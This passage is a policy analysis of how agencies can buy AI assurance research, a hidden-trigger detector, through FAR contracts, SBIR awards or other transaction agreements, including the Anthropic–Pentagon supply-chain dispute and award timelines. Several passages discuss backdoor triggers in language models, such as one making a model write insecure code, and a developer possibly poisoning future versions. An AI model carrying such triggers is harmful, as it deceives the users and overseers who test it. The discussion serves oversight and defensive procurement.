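| Civilian FAR contract | Anything, if the engineers first wrote it under the contract; restricted use, if they developed it at their own expense | No fixed end |
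| Defense contract under the FAR | Anything, if the government paid for all the development; use for government purposes, if both sides paid; restricted use, if the engineers paid for all of it | Usually five years for code that both sides paid for |
| SBIR award | Use it inside the government, but generally not disclose it outside | At least 20 years from the award |
| OT | Whatever the two sides agree | As agreed |

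Suppose the engineers wrote the core of the detector with their own savings and then built a testing tool under the award. Under a civilian FAR contract, the agency could give the testing tool to a rival company or post it online, but could use the core only in limited ways. Under an SBIR award, the agency could not normally show either part to a rival.

When the 20-year SBIR protection period ends, the government may use the data, and let others use it, for government purposes. Few AI tools will be worth much by then, so for a detector the protection is close to permanent. The engineers have to label their code with the prescribed notice, or they risk losing the protection.

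This protection helps a small firm sell its product but makes the product harder to check. The agency might want a second team to look for mistakes in the detector, and the best-qualified team could well be a competitor. Some support contractors may see SBIR data under a duty of confidentiality, but a competitor would normally need the engineers' permission. The agency cannot make the award depend on that permission, so it has to negotiate after it has committed itself. Under an OT, the two sides can agree on who may see the data before they sign. For example, the engineers might keep all commercial rights but let the agency show the code to three named evaluators.

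Rights in code are of little use to an agency if no one has to deliver the code. Research contracts under the FAR usually let the agency order data produced under the contract for up to three years after the agency accepts the work. An OT gives the agency this right only if the parties write it in, so the agreement should list the source code, test models and settings as deliverables.

The agency may also need to change the tool. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reports that the Defense Department published a guide in August 2025 on acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. The department wanted to secure the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life, in some cases without the original developer. It had learned from aircraft and vehicles that a buyer without those rights can end up dependent on one supplier. The problem could arise sooner with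 a detector, since engineers may have to adapt it to each new generation of models.

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a contractor or grantee may keep the patent on an invention it makes with federal money. It must report the invention and give the government a free license to use it. In limited circumstances, the agency can also force the owner to license the invention to others. The act covers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, so it does not automatically apply to OTs. The parties to an OT can copy the act's terms, weaken them or leave them out. For a tool made mostly of software, the terms on code and data will usually matter more than those on patents.

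### Who may publish

A contractor under the standard civilian data clause may generally publish the data it produces, unless the contract provides otherwise. Defense contracts are stricter and commonly require the contracting officer's approval before a company releases even unclassified information about the work, with an exception for fundamental research. SBIR data rules limit what the government may disclose, but whether the firm may publish depends on the contract, grant or OT used to make the award. In an OT, the parties negotiate the publication terms.

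In a contract or an OT, DARPA can require a team to get written approval before it publishes results. Whether it does depends largely on whether the work is fundamental research, meaning basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily share. Under a 1985 presidential directive, agencies are to leave such research unrestricted unless they classify it. University research usually counts as fundamental, while a company's prototype often does not, so in a joint project the university may be free to publish its part while its industrial partner needs approval. DARPA can also seek wider release, as it did when it expected CLARA's teams to release their software as open source.

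Publication matters more for safety findings than for most military research because the people at risk often work outside the agency that paid for the work. If the engineers find a trigger that makes a popular open model write insecure code, the Army can stop using the model, but hospitals and banks that run it will not know about the trigger unless somebody tells them. Other researchers also cannot check the finding for errors unless it is published.

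There is good reason to delay publication, because an attacker could use the trigger before anyone has repaired the model. Computer security researchers commonly tell the developer in private and then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. An assurance agreement could follow the same practice. A rule that requires permission to publish works badly without a deadline, because an official can block publication by not replying.

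### What the government may inspect

FAR research contracts generally let officials test the work while it is under way and let auditors check the costs that a contractor asks the government to reimburse. SBIR has no general inspection rule of its own, so the terms of the underlying award apply. Under an OT, the government has only the inspection rights it negotiated, apart from GAO's access to records on larger prototype agreements.

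A financial audit shows little about whether a detector works. To judge that, the agency would need the test logs, the records of how the engineers made their practice models, and someone who can interpret them.

The military's use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, illustrates how little each side may see. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the dispute described below. Before each new version goes into use, the Defense Department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

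The department could therefore observe how Claude behaved in tests but could not be sure why. Anthropic could restrict certain uses in writing, but it could not directly check whether the department complied.

### Who decides how the product is used

When an agency pays for custom research under the FAR, it normally decides how to use the result, within the law. For commercial software, agencies generally accept the vendor's usual license terms if these are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs, so a usage policy can come with the product. SBIR protection controls who may see the firm's data, but it does not let the firm veto a mission. An OT has no default rule on use, which made the department's agreements with the frontier companies an important test.

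The department signed those agreements in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for up to $200 million each. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* is based on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. The department was mainly buying capability, with some assurance work included.

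Under all four agreements, the companies would brief the department on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading. The department could in turn give them briefings on missions and threats, along with benchmark datasets for military uses. These datasets would help a company build a useful product, but the department would need a separate held-out set to measure the product's performance fairly.

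The closest thing to assurance research was a series of exercises in "risk forecasting" and "threat ideation", in which the companies would predict the dangers of their own upcoming models. The companies are in some ways the best source for these predictions, because they see unreleased models before anyone else. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She argued that the forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and tended to focus on risks that suited the companies, and she called for independent assessment. Her objection is strong if the exercises replace outside testing, but weaker if they only suggest what outside testers should look for.

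Later amendments added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 includes a section titled "System Oversight", which is also redacted in full. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Claude was already in military use when the dispute began. Anthropic's policy for defense users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction before it deployed Claude on a new platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

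On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. The memo also told officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the memo as covering a model's built-in safeguards as well as the contract terms. She reports that GSA has drafted a similar rule for civilian agencies.

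Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which he described as a way to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

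The formal designation followed on March 3. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the department had used two separate laws. The company had to challenge them in different courts, which reached different results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic on March 26, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a page in Clearinghouse's litigation database. The law in her case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism and denied it due process. She set the designation aside and blocked both the order to contractors and the measures agencies had taken to carry out the president's directive. The department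 remained free to end its own contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it heard the case. On September 25, it ruled for the department, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law.

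Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the statute was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being labeled a threat.

The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government's appeal in the California case was also pending in October.

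Congress may also change the law. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense bill under discussion in July would bar the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule a lawful decision. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the security case in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He added that he doubted the company would keep the software working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

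Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department's position. He argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic argued that its limits came from knowledge of its own product. From training and testing Claude, it thought the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In May, the company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a government that dislikes the model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

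The evidence undermined the claim that Anthropic could interfere with an operation. Neither side disputed in California that the company could not reach a deployed model, and the department's lawyers dropped the point, arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Michael had also written to Amodei on March 4, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

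The argument about future versions is harder to dismiss. The D.C. Circuit's majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using an old one forever. Judge Lin noted that the department tests every version and had not explained why its tests would miss a problem. But ordinary tests tend to miss a well-hidden trigger. A reliable detector would help with that risk whichever company supplied the model, and the department's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

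Anthropic's two limits also differ in how far research could settle the dispute over each. The two sides could in principle have agreed on a test of whether Claude is reliable enough for a given weapon and paid an independent team to run it, but testing could not settle how much surveillance of Americans the law should allow.

### OpenAI and "minimal refusal rates"

The released documents also include a dispute over what OpenAI agreed to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of the company's agreement, numbered P00003. One deliverable was the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined in the document as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 in a separate document signed on February 6.

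OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. Its spokesperson said that the department proposed it in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it and that the final agreement left it out.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Defense Department needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Defense Department spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

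OpenAI may well be right, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong file. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The version signed on February 27 has the same heading about testing and refinement, but all the text beneath it is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether that work is meant to find dangerous behavior or to stop the model from refusing requests, either of which could reasonably go under the heading of "testing and evaluation".

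### What an OT leaves to the parties

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, uses the dispute to argue that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI. She points out that the statutory process for contract disputes does not cover OTs, so the parties have only the remedies they wrote into the agreement. They may copy the FAR's procedures but are not required to.

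She also doubts that contract remedies would help much in a case like this. A company can end its agreement over a forbidden use only after the use has happened. The restrictions may not be in the agreement that matters, because Claude reached classified networks through another company, Palantir.

OpenAI relies partly on technical controls. It says it runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of the safety software and can check for forbidden uses itself. Such controls could stop a use before it happened. But Tillipman points out that if the safety software blocked a lawful use, it is unclear whether the software or the "any lawful use" term would prevail.

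The case for flexibility is that the standard rules would not have protected Anthropic's limits either. As Trope explains, the FAR's disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while the two sides argue. The usual remedy is money, often paid much later. The parties to an OT can agree to better terms, such as letting either side pause the work or having an outside expert settle technical questions. But the terms can also be worse for a company, as in DARPA's sample agreement, where DARPA's own deputy director makes the final decision on disputes.

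How much a company gains from the freedom to negotiate terms depends on its bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. If a company of Anthropic's size could not keep two restrictions, a firm of six engineers with one government customer is unlikely to get many of the terms it wants.

Tillipman is right that an OT has no remedies of its own, and a small firm should take that seriously. But the Anthropic dispute is weak evidence that a FAR contract would have served the company better. The department made the supply chain designations under separate laws, which it can apply to a supplier under either instrument. In its petition for rehearing, reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the D.C. ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.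 An evaluator that insisted on its right to publish would also be refusing a demand, although there is no sign that the department would treat a small research team this way.

### Clauses for a buyer of assurance

An agency that wants evidence it can rely on needs four things that an OT will not supply unless somebody writes them in.

The engineers should deliver the raw records of every test, including failed and abandoned ones, with the exact model versions and settings they used. With only a summary, the government could read that the detector caught 18 of 20 triggers without learning of four worse runs.

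**Reproducible code.** The agency should receive everything a second team would need to repeat the work, and the right to give it to that team. If the engineers will not hand over their source code, they could let an evaluator examine it on their premises, or deliver a version that others can run but not read. The second option lets others repeat the tests but not find out why the detector fails. The agency should expect to pay more for fuller access, because the engineers give up some of the secrecy that makes their product valuable.

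The agreement should allow publication after a fixed review period, perhaps 60 days, and treat silence as consent. The agency could remove classified material and delay details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to remove a finding because the finding is embarrassing. The company whose model the engineers tested could correct factual errors but should not be able to block publication.

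Evaluators should disclose any investment, contract or job offer that links them to the developer of the model they are testing. The developer should not pay them, choose the tests or edit the report. They will still need its cooperation, since testing for hidden behavior often requires access to a model's internal workings. An other transaction agreement with the evaluators cannot bind a developer that has not signed it, so the agency would have to get that access, and the developer's consent to publication, in its own agreement with the developer. The best time to ask is before the agency commits to buying the model.

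## Time to award and the cost of competing

Negotiating terms like these takes time. DARPA's schedule for CLARA, its program for AI systems with answers that software can prove, shows roughly how long the wait is and what causes it.

### Where the time goes

DARPA posted the CLARA notice on February 10, 2026. It asked for a one-page abstract by March 2 and a full proposal by April 17, and aimed to make awards by June 16. Applicants therefore had 66 days to write, and DARPA had another 60 to evaluate the proposals, check the winners' foreign ties and negotiate. Winning teams are paid later, after they finish a milestone and DARPA accepts it.

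The abstract had the tightest deadline. One applicant asked DARPA whether it was really due just 11 days after the information session and whether applicants could submit it late, but DARPA kept the date.

DARPA promises to start investments of this kind less than 120 days after "idea inception". *Disruptioneering* (2025), the DARPA announcement that covers CLARA, defines inception as the day the agency posts the notice, so any months its staff spent developing the idea do not count. CLARA's first schedule was just within this limit. Granted AI reported a proposal deadline of April 10 and a target award date of June 9, 119 days after posting. DARPA then postponed both dates by a week, which put the target award date 126 days after posting and made the open period longer than the announcement's 60-day maximum. A second amendment from DARPA (2026) did not change the new dates.

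DARPA does not appear to have announced any CLARA awards since, so it is unclear whether it met the June target.

An OT can save an agency time because it is exempt from the FAR's 45-day response time for research notices. But DARPA gave CLARA's applicants longer than that. DARPA (2026) gave applicants 50 days for an August 2026 notice that also allowed procurement contracts. A short application period doesn't always help a small team, since it favors companies that knew the notice was coming.

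### Promised and measured times

The best evidence on OTs comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military. DIU aims to sign a prototype OT within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) found that 85% of DIU's awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 took longer than 90 days, averaging about 172. DIU's own figure for fiscal 2022 was 142 business days (ExecutiveGov, 2023), or about 200 calendar days. Officials told GAO that they would keep the goal but regarded it as an ideal they could not achieve soon.

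Award times are better documented for SBIR than for OTs. The Small Business Administration requires most agencies to tell applicants the result within 90 days of the closing date and recommends that they issue the award within 180. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022) covers 6,771 SBIR and STTR awards made in fiscal 2021, before the lapse of 2025–26. Agencies issued 82% of them on time.

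| Route | Period timed | Target | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA AI Exploration OTs | Idea to start of work | Under 90 days | No public figure |
| DARPA CLARA OTs | Notice to award | Under 120 days, later 126 | Award date unknown |
| DIU prototype OTs, fiscal 2016–23 | Proposal to award | 60 to 90 days | 85% took longer than 90 days, averaging about 172 |
| SBIR and STTR, all agencies, fiscal 2021 | Closing date to award | 180 days at most agencies | Median 151 days, mean 182 |
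| National Science Foundation, SBIR and STTR only, fiscal 2021 | Closing date to award | 15 months | Median 232 days |
| National Institutes of Health, SBIR and STTR only, fiscal 2021 | Closing date to award | 15 months | Median 252 days |

These figures do not show that OTs are faster than SBIR awards. The comparison is slightly unfair to DIU, because many SBIR awards are small Phase I studies that need little negotiation. Agencies issued 90% of Phase I awards on time in fiscal 2021 but only 69% of Phase II awards. Even so, there is little evidence to support choosing an OT purely for speed.

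Time to award depends at least as much on the agency as on the instrument. From fiscal 2016 to 2021, the Defense Department issued 65% of its SBIR and STTR awards on time, compared with 85% at civilian agencies under the same recommended timeline. DARPA consistently met the 90-day deadline for telling applicants the result, but did not consistently issue the awards on time. This suggests that the delays came after review, in negotiation and paperwork.

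Timeliness also depended on the type of contract. Fewer than half of the cost-reimbursement SBIR contracts were awarded on time. Most of these were Phase II awards, so they give some idea of how long a traditional research contract takes to award when an agency has to examine a small company's costs. Paying a fixed amount for each milestone avoids some of that work, whether the agency uses an OT or a FAR contract.

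In 2020, 11 of 29 agencies issued at least half of their awards late, according to an earlier GAO review. GAO reports that since October 2023 the public SBIR database has included the dates a company needs to check an agency's timeliness before applying.

Small companies told GAO that late awards had forced them to lay off employees or cut their hours, and had made hiring harder. The six engineers spend $50,000 a month. With no other income, they would spend about $280,000 during a wait of 172 days and about $250,000 during the median SBIR wait of 151 days. Few teams can wait that long without income, so they take other work and may not be free when the award arrives.

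New AI models could arrive much faster than this. A developer releasing four models every seven weeks, for example, would release about 14 during a 172-day wait. Models in the same family often have much in common, so the engineers would not have to rebuild their hidden-behavior detector for each one. But a proposal that named particular models to test could be out of date before anyone signed it. An agency could avoid this by writing the milestone around a class of models, such as the strongest open model available on the test date.

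### The odds, and what a proposal costs

DIU received 1,768 proposals in fiscal 2023 and awarded 90 prototype contracts, or about one for every 20 proposals. The ratio was almost the same the year before. This ratio is only a rough guide to a company's chances, because some awards are for proposals submitted in an earlier year.

A team can estimate what it will spend on proposals for each award it wins:

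average cost per award = cost of one proposal ÷ chance of winning

If a full proposal takes two of the engineers three weeks, it costs about $11,500 at their rate of spending. With a one in 20 chance of winning, they would spend about $230,000 on proposals for each award, more than many Phase I awards are worth.

DIU reduces this cost by asking for less at the start. A company first sends a paper or slide deck, typically no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU invites some companies to pitch and requests full proposals only from those whose pitches succeed. If the first submission took one engineer-week and DIU asked two of every 20 teams for a full proposal, the average effort per award would fall from 120 engineer-weeks to 32, which would cost about $62,000. The odds of winning would stay the same, but 18 of the 20 teams would spend one week on a losing bid instead of six.

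Experienced SBIR companies have better odds. Erin Neal's clients win with about one proposal in five. At $11,500 a proposal, each award would take about $57,500 in proposal costs.

### What an OT removes and what it adds

| Cost of entry | Effect of using an OT |
|---|---|
| Federal registration | Stays |
| Government-approved accounting system | Usually goes, if the agency pays fixed sums for milestones |
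| Justifying the price | Gets lighter, but stays |
| Screening for foreign ties | Stays for fundamental research at DARPA |
| Cybersecurity rules | Stay in DARPA's model research agreement |
| Legal advice on custom terms | Grows, if the team wants changes |
| Consortium membership and any dues | Added, if the agency buys through a consortium |

A company saves the most on the accounting system, because it has little need for one if its only government income is a fixed sum per milestone.

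But an OT proposal can still require many documents. For a Disruptioneering project such as CLARA, DARPA asks for a summary slide, a technical volume, a price volume, an administrative volume and a workbook showing how the team calculated its costs. The team also has to show that its price is reasonable. DARPA wants the proposal to stay valid for 365 days so that it can fund a second phase later, which means an AI team has to predict the price of computing a year ahead.

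A team that wants different terms must edit DARPA's model agreement and submit the changes with its proposal, so it needs a lawyer before it knows whether it has won. If legal review cost $10,000, it would nearly double the engineers' cost per attempt. They could accept the model agreement as it stands, but they would give up the freedom to negotiate, which is much of the reason to prefer an OT.

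The engineers may not get an OT at all. Under DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2023), a general call for ideas in AI and computing, companies could ask for one, but the contracting officer alone decided whether to use one. The engineers would have to price their proposal without knowing which accounting rules would apply.

Foreign-ties screening adds work and uncertainty under most instruments. For fundamental research OTs, DARPA assesses the senior and key staff of each selected team and completes the review before making the award. The 2023 call describes a similar review for universities and nonprofits. DARPA gave most weight to people's professional and financial activities over the previous four years, and a team rated high-risk could propose a remedy, such as replacing the person concerned. A university laboratory can probably find a substitute, but the engineers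 would lose a sixth of their company, and perhaps the only person who understands how the detector works.

However, an OT can be more open about nationality than an SBIR award. DARPA told CLARA's applicants that Chinese citizens on work visas could serve as key staff, and that a US citizen working abroad could join a team if DARPA found the risk acceptable. If four of the six engineers were on work visas, their company would fail SBIR's ownership test but could still apply to CLARA.

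People who want to help several teams face extra requirements. A specialist in formal proofs, for example, might be useful to three CLARA teams. DARPA allows the specialist to help all three but requires a plan that protects each team's secrets and shows that the government will not pay twice for the same work. AI assurance is a small field where many teams want the same few experts, so many teams could have to write such plans.

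### Pitch Day

DARPA's Defense Sciences Office tried a lighter process in its 2025–26 Pitch Day, which aimed to "break down barriers of entry" for newcomers, according to a copy of the notice in governmentcontracts.us' *DSO Pitch Day Solicitation*. Winners would receive research OTs worth up to $400,000 for nine months of work. DARPA (2025) told a visa holder that non-US people and organizations could take part if they complied with security and export laws.

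Most of the details come from *DSO Pitch Day Solicitation* (2025), a summary of DARPA's files by the contract database Sweetspot. Applicants sent a four-page abstract, a one-page executive summary, a draft presentation and disclosure forms for key staff. DARPA judged only the abstract at this stage. It planned to invite selected teams to pitch in person in Florida on January 14, 2026, and to give them feedback on their presentations beforehand. Winners could choose to receive their award within either five or 30 days of the event.

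The payment plan was short too:

| Month | What the team delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A briefing on its technical plan, and a plan for managing data |
| 4 | A result that the team proposes |
| 6 | Another result that the team proposes |
| 8 | A final briefing and report, with all the data |

DARPA saved time mainly by leaving little to negotiate. It fixed the payments in advance, supplied a standard agreement, and did not allow subcontractors or outside consultants, whose prices it would have had to check. It also refused to pay for profit, travel or publication, which kept the budgets simple but meant that a small company would have had to pay for its own trip to Florida.

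DARPA (2025) changed the standard terms while the call was open. It replaced "limited rights" in the data with government purpose rights, which generally let the government share data with other contractors for its own purposes. The same amendment required only the lead researcher, rather than all key staff, to attend the pitch. This helped small teams, but the change in data rights mattered more to companies with something to sell.

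The five-day award time excludes the wait before the pitch. Applicants waited 79 days from the abstract deadline of October 27 to the pitch, and would have waited 84 to 109 days from that deadline for an award. If DARPA then took 15 days to accept the first milestone and 30 to pay for it, the first money would have arrived about five or six months after the deadline. This is still quicker than many of the awards GAO studied, and the early stages cost applicants very little.

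The call was also open for only 20 days. Applicants needed a federal registration, and DARPA warns elsewhere that parts of the submission process, including registration, can take from a day to a month. A company that had never worked with the government could have seen the notice on the day it came out and still missed the deadline. That is a strange flaw in a program aimed at newcomers. DARPA could fix it by announcing the dates earlier or by letting teams register after it invites them to pitch.

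Nine months of the engineers' time would cost $450,000, which is over the limit. The first two stages of their plan, a set of practice models and a detector that works on small models, would fit, at $350,000 and seven months. But the engineers could not add a profit to cover the risk of failure. They would need milestones that paid for a completed test, whatever the result. They would also have to check that DARPA had not excluded their approach, as it did with certain AI approaches.

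DARPA has kept using the format. Its Multi X Office scheduled an invitation-only event in Chicago for November 2, 2026, according to the *2026 MXO Pitch Day Special Notice*.

The Air Force had already tried something similar within SBIR. Under its open topics, it cut Phase I awards to at most $50,000 and three months. GAO reported that this brought in new companies and sped up awards. By design, only about 20% of the Phase I winners went on to Phase II, so much of the competition took place after companies had received some money. A small team would probably rather be eliminated then than after writing a long proposal at its own expense.

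### Proposals written with AI

The average number of proposals for each DIU notice rose from 45 in fiscal 2022 to 54 in fiscal 2023. The director of the Defense Department's SBIR program has since spoken of a surge in AI-generated proposals, but without a public count, it is unclear how much of any recent growth is due to AI.

Agencies have begun to adjust their rules. Pitch Day applicants had to disclose their use of AI tools. In a 2026 call for general research ideas, DARPA allowed each lead researcher only one submission at a time and warned that it might reject any others sent before it replied. Whatever its purpose, that rule would stop a researcher from submitting a dozen machine-written ideas at once. SBIR's new proposal caps should have a similar effect on companies.

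Using AI to write proposals more cheaply may not reduce what teams spend per award won. If AI halves the cost of a proposal and twice as many teams apply for the same number of awards, each team's chance of winning halves on average, so the cost per award stays the same. The agency also has twice as many proposals to read, so review could take longer unless it uses AI too.

The best response for assurance work is probably to judge teams on something other than their written proposals, such as a hackathon where they look for triggers planted in models. A team that could only write a good proposal would have to guess, and a few rounds with new models would reveal that.

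### Who gets the money

OTs are supposed to bring in new companies, but a few recipients account for most of the recorded spending. GAO found that ten vendors accounted for $35.9 billion of the $62.9 billion (57%) that the Defense Department committed through prototype and production OTs from fiscal 2021 to 2024.

That figure overstates the concentration. Four of the ten manage consortia, and together they account for $24.5 billion. The largest, Advanced Technology International, is recorded as receiving $15.5 billion but passed most of it on to consortium members. Four traditional defense contractors, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, received $8.2 billion between them. The other two, Microsoft and AstraZeneca, received $3.2 billion.

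The six companies that were not consortium managers received 18% of the total. Their actual share may be higher, because large contractors can also receive money through a consortium, and these totals do not show the final recipients.

The figures for nontraditional contractors also need careful reading, because large companies can qualify. Microsoft and AstraZeneca both count as nontraditional, and both can easily afford lawyers. The Army originally gave Microsoft a production OT worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, although it later reduced the program. An agency could therefore send most of its OT money to nontraditional contractors without funding any start-ups.

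DIU's record is more encouraging for small companies. Doug Beck, then its director, told the House Armed Services Committee that it had made 531 prototype awards to 411 vendors, of which 68% were small businesses and 32% were new to the department. But Beck was counting awards or vendors, while GAO was counting dollars, so small companies can win most of the agreements even if large ones receive most of the money.

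### Companies that win SBIR awards repeatedly

SBIR excludes large companies, but some small companies have won awards year after year, and critics call them "SBIR mills". According to Crowell & Moring, certain legislators believe these companies have taken a disproportionate share of the awards without giving the government enough in return. Senator Ernst proposed a lifetime cap that would have excluded the biggest winners, but Congress adopted limits on proposals instead.

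The critics have a good argument about the cost of competing. A company that applies every year has staff who know the forms, an accounting system that auditors have already seen and old proposals it can reuse, so each bid costs it less and it can submit more of them. Some of its success may therefore come from skill at winning awards, and the six engineers could lose to it even if their detector were better. If the company never sells anything outside the program, the government may also have paid for a long series of prototypes that nobody uses.

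The case for repeat winners is that they competed for each award and agencies chose them. An office that has found a reliable laboratory for unusual sensors has good reason to go back to it. Some of these companies are really contract researchers, and a study or a test can give an agency what it needs even if the company never sells a product. A lifetime cap would also restrict companies simply for having served the government well for a long time.

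The case for companies that win many awards is somewhat stronger in AI assurance research, where some of the most useful studies have few paying customers and judging a company by its private sales would be a mistake. But an agency that relied on the same evaluator for ten years would also miss whatever that evaluator misses. It would do better to look at what each company's earlier awards produced, and to reserve some awards for newcomers, than to set a limit based only on how much a company has won. The proposal caps stop a company from flooding a competition with bids, but they don't consider past results or reserve awards for newcomers, and an experienced company can still put its best proposal writers on the few bids it is allowed.

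## What studies and audits show about results

The effects of a company's earlier awards are hard to measure because agencies try to fund the most promising companies, which often do well without help. If SBIR winners later raise more money than rejected applicants, the awards may have helped them, or the agency may have picked well. Economists have found a way to separate these explanations for some SBIR awards, but the evidence on OTs consists mainly of audits and case studies, which cannot separate them.

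### Firms just above and below the line

Suppose an agency ranks 30 applicants and can fund ten. The first is probably much better than the thirtieth, so comparing those two reveals little about the award's effect. The tenth and eleventh are probably about equally good, but only the tenth gets the money. If companies just above the cutoff do consistently better than those just below it over many competitions, the award is the likely reason. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, works only if nobody can move a favored company above the cutoff.

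Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used this method on the Energy Department's SBIR grants. The rankings run from 1995 to 2013 and come from two offices, one for renewable energy and efficiency and one for fossil energy (Howell 2019). A first award roughly doubled a company's chance of getting venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014). Winners also had more patents and revenue, and companies short of cash gained most.

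These awards were usually only about $150,000. Howell's explanation, quoted by the technology policy institute ITIF (2017), is that the money pays for "proof-of-concept work that reduces investor uncertainty about the technology." She thinks it is unlikely that the award acts as a seal of approval. Her explanation fits the six engineers with their hidden-behavior detector quite well. An investor cannot easily judge whether their idea will work, and $150,000 would cover three months of their costs while they tried it on small models.

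Phase II awards of about $1 million each had no measurable effect except a small one on patents weighted by later citations. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of her own research, offers an explanation. Almost 40% of Phase I winners did not apply for Phase II, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital. The rules at the time excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors, so some of the most promising companies never entered the comparison.

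### Open topics compared with conventional ones

From 2018, the Air Force ran open SBIR topics, which let companies propose their own ideas, alongside conventional ones. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared companies that narrowly won awards with those that narrowly lost, in both kinds of topic. Their main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award. The researchers followed these companies until January 2023.

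The Air Force's scoring suited the method because three evaluators scored each proposal independently and the available budget determined how many companies won. One evaluator could not easily have decided the result, and the researchers found no sign that companies' scores bunched just above the winning cutoff.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open topic | Effect of winning a conventional topic |
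|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital | Up about 12 points | No effect |
| At least one patent | Up 8.9 points | Down, but the evidence is weak |
| Patent that draws on a wide range of fields | Up 7 points | No effect |
| More than one further SBIR award | No effect | Up, but the evidence is weak |

The effect on defense contracts is large, at 69% of the average rate in the sample. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine months.

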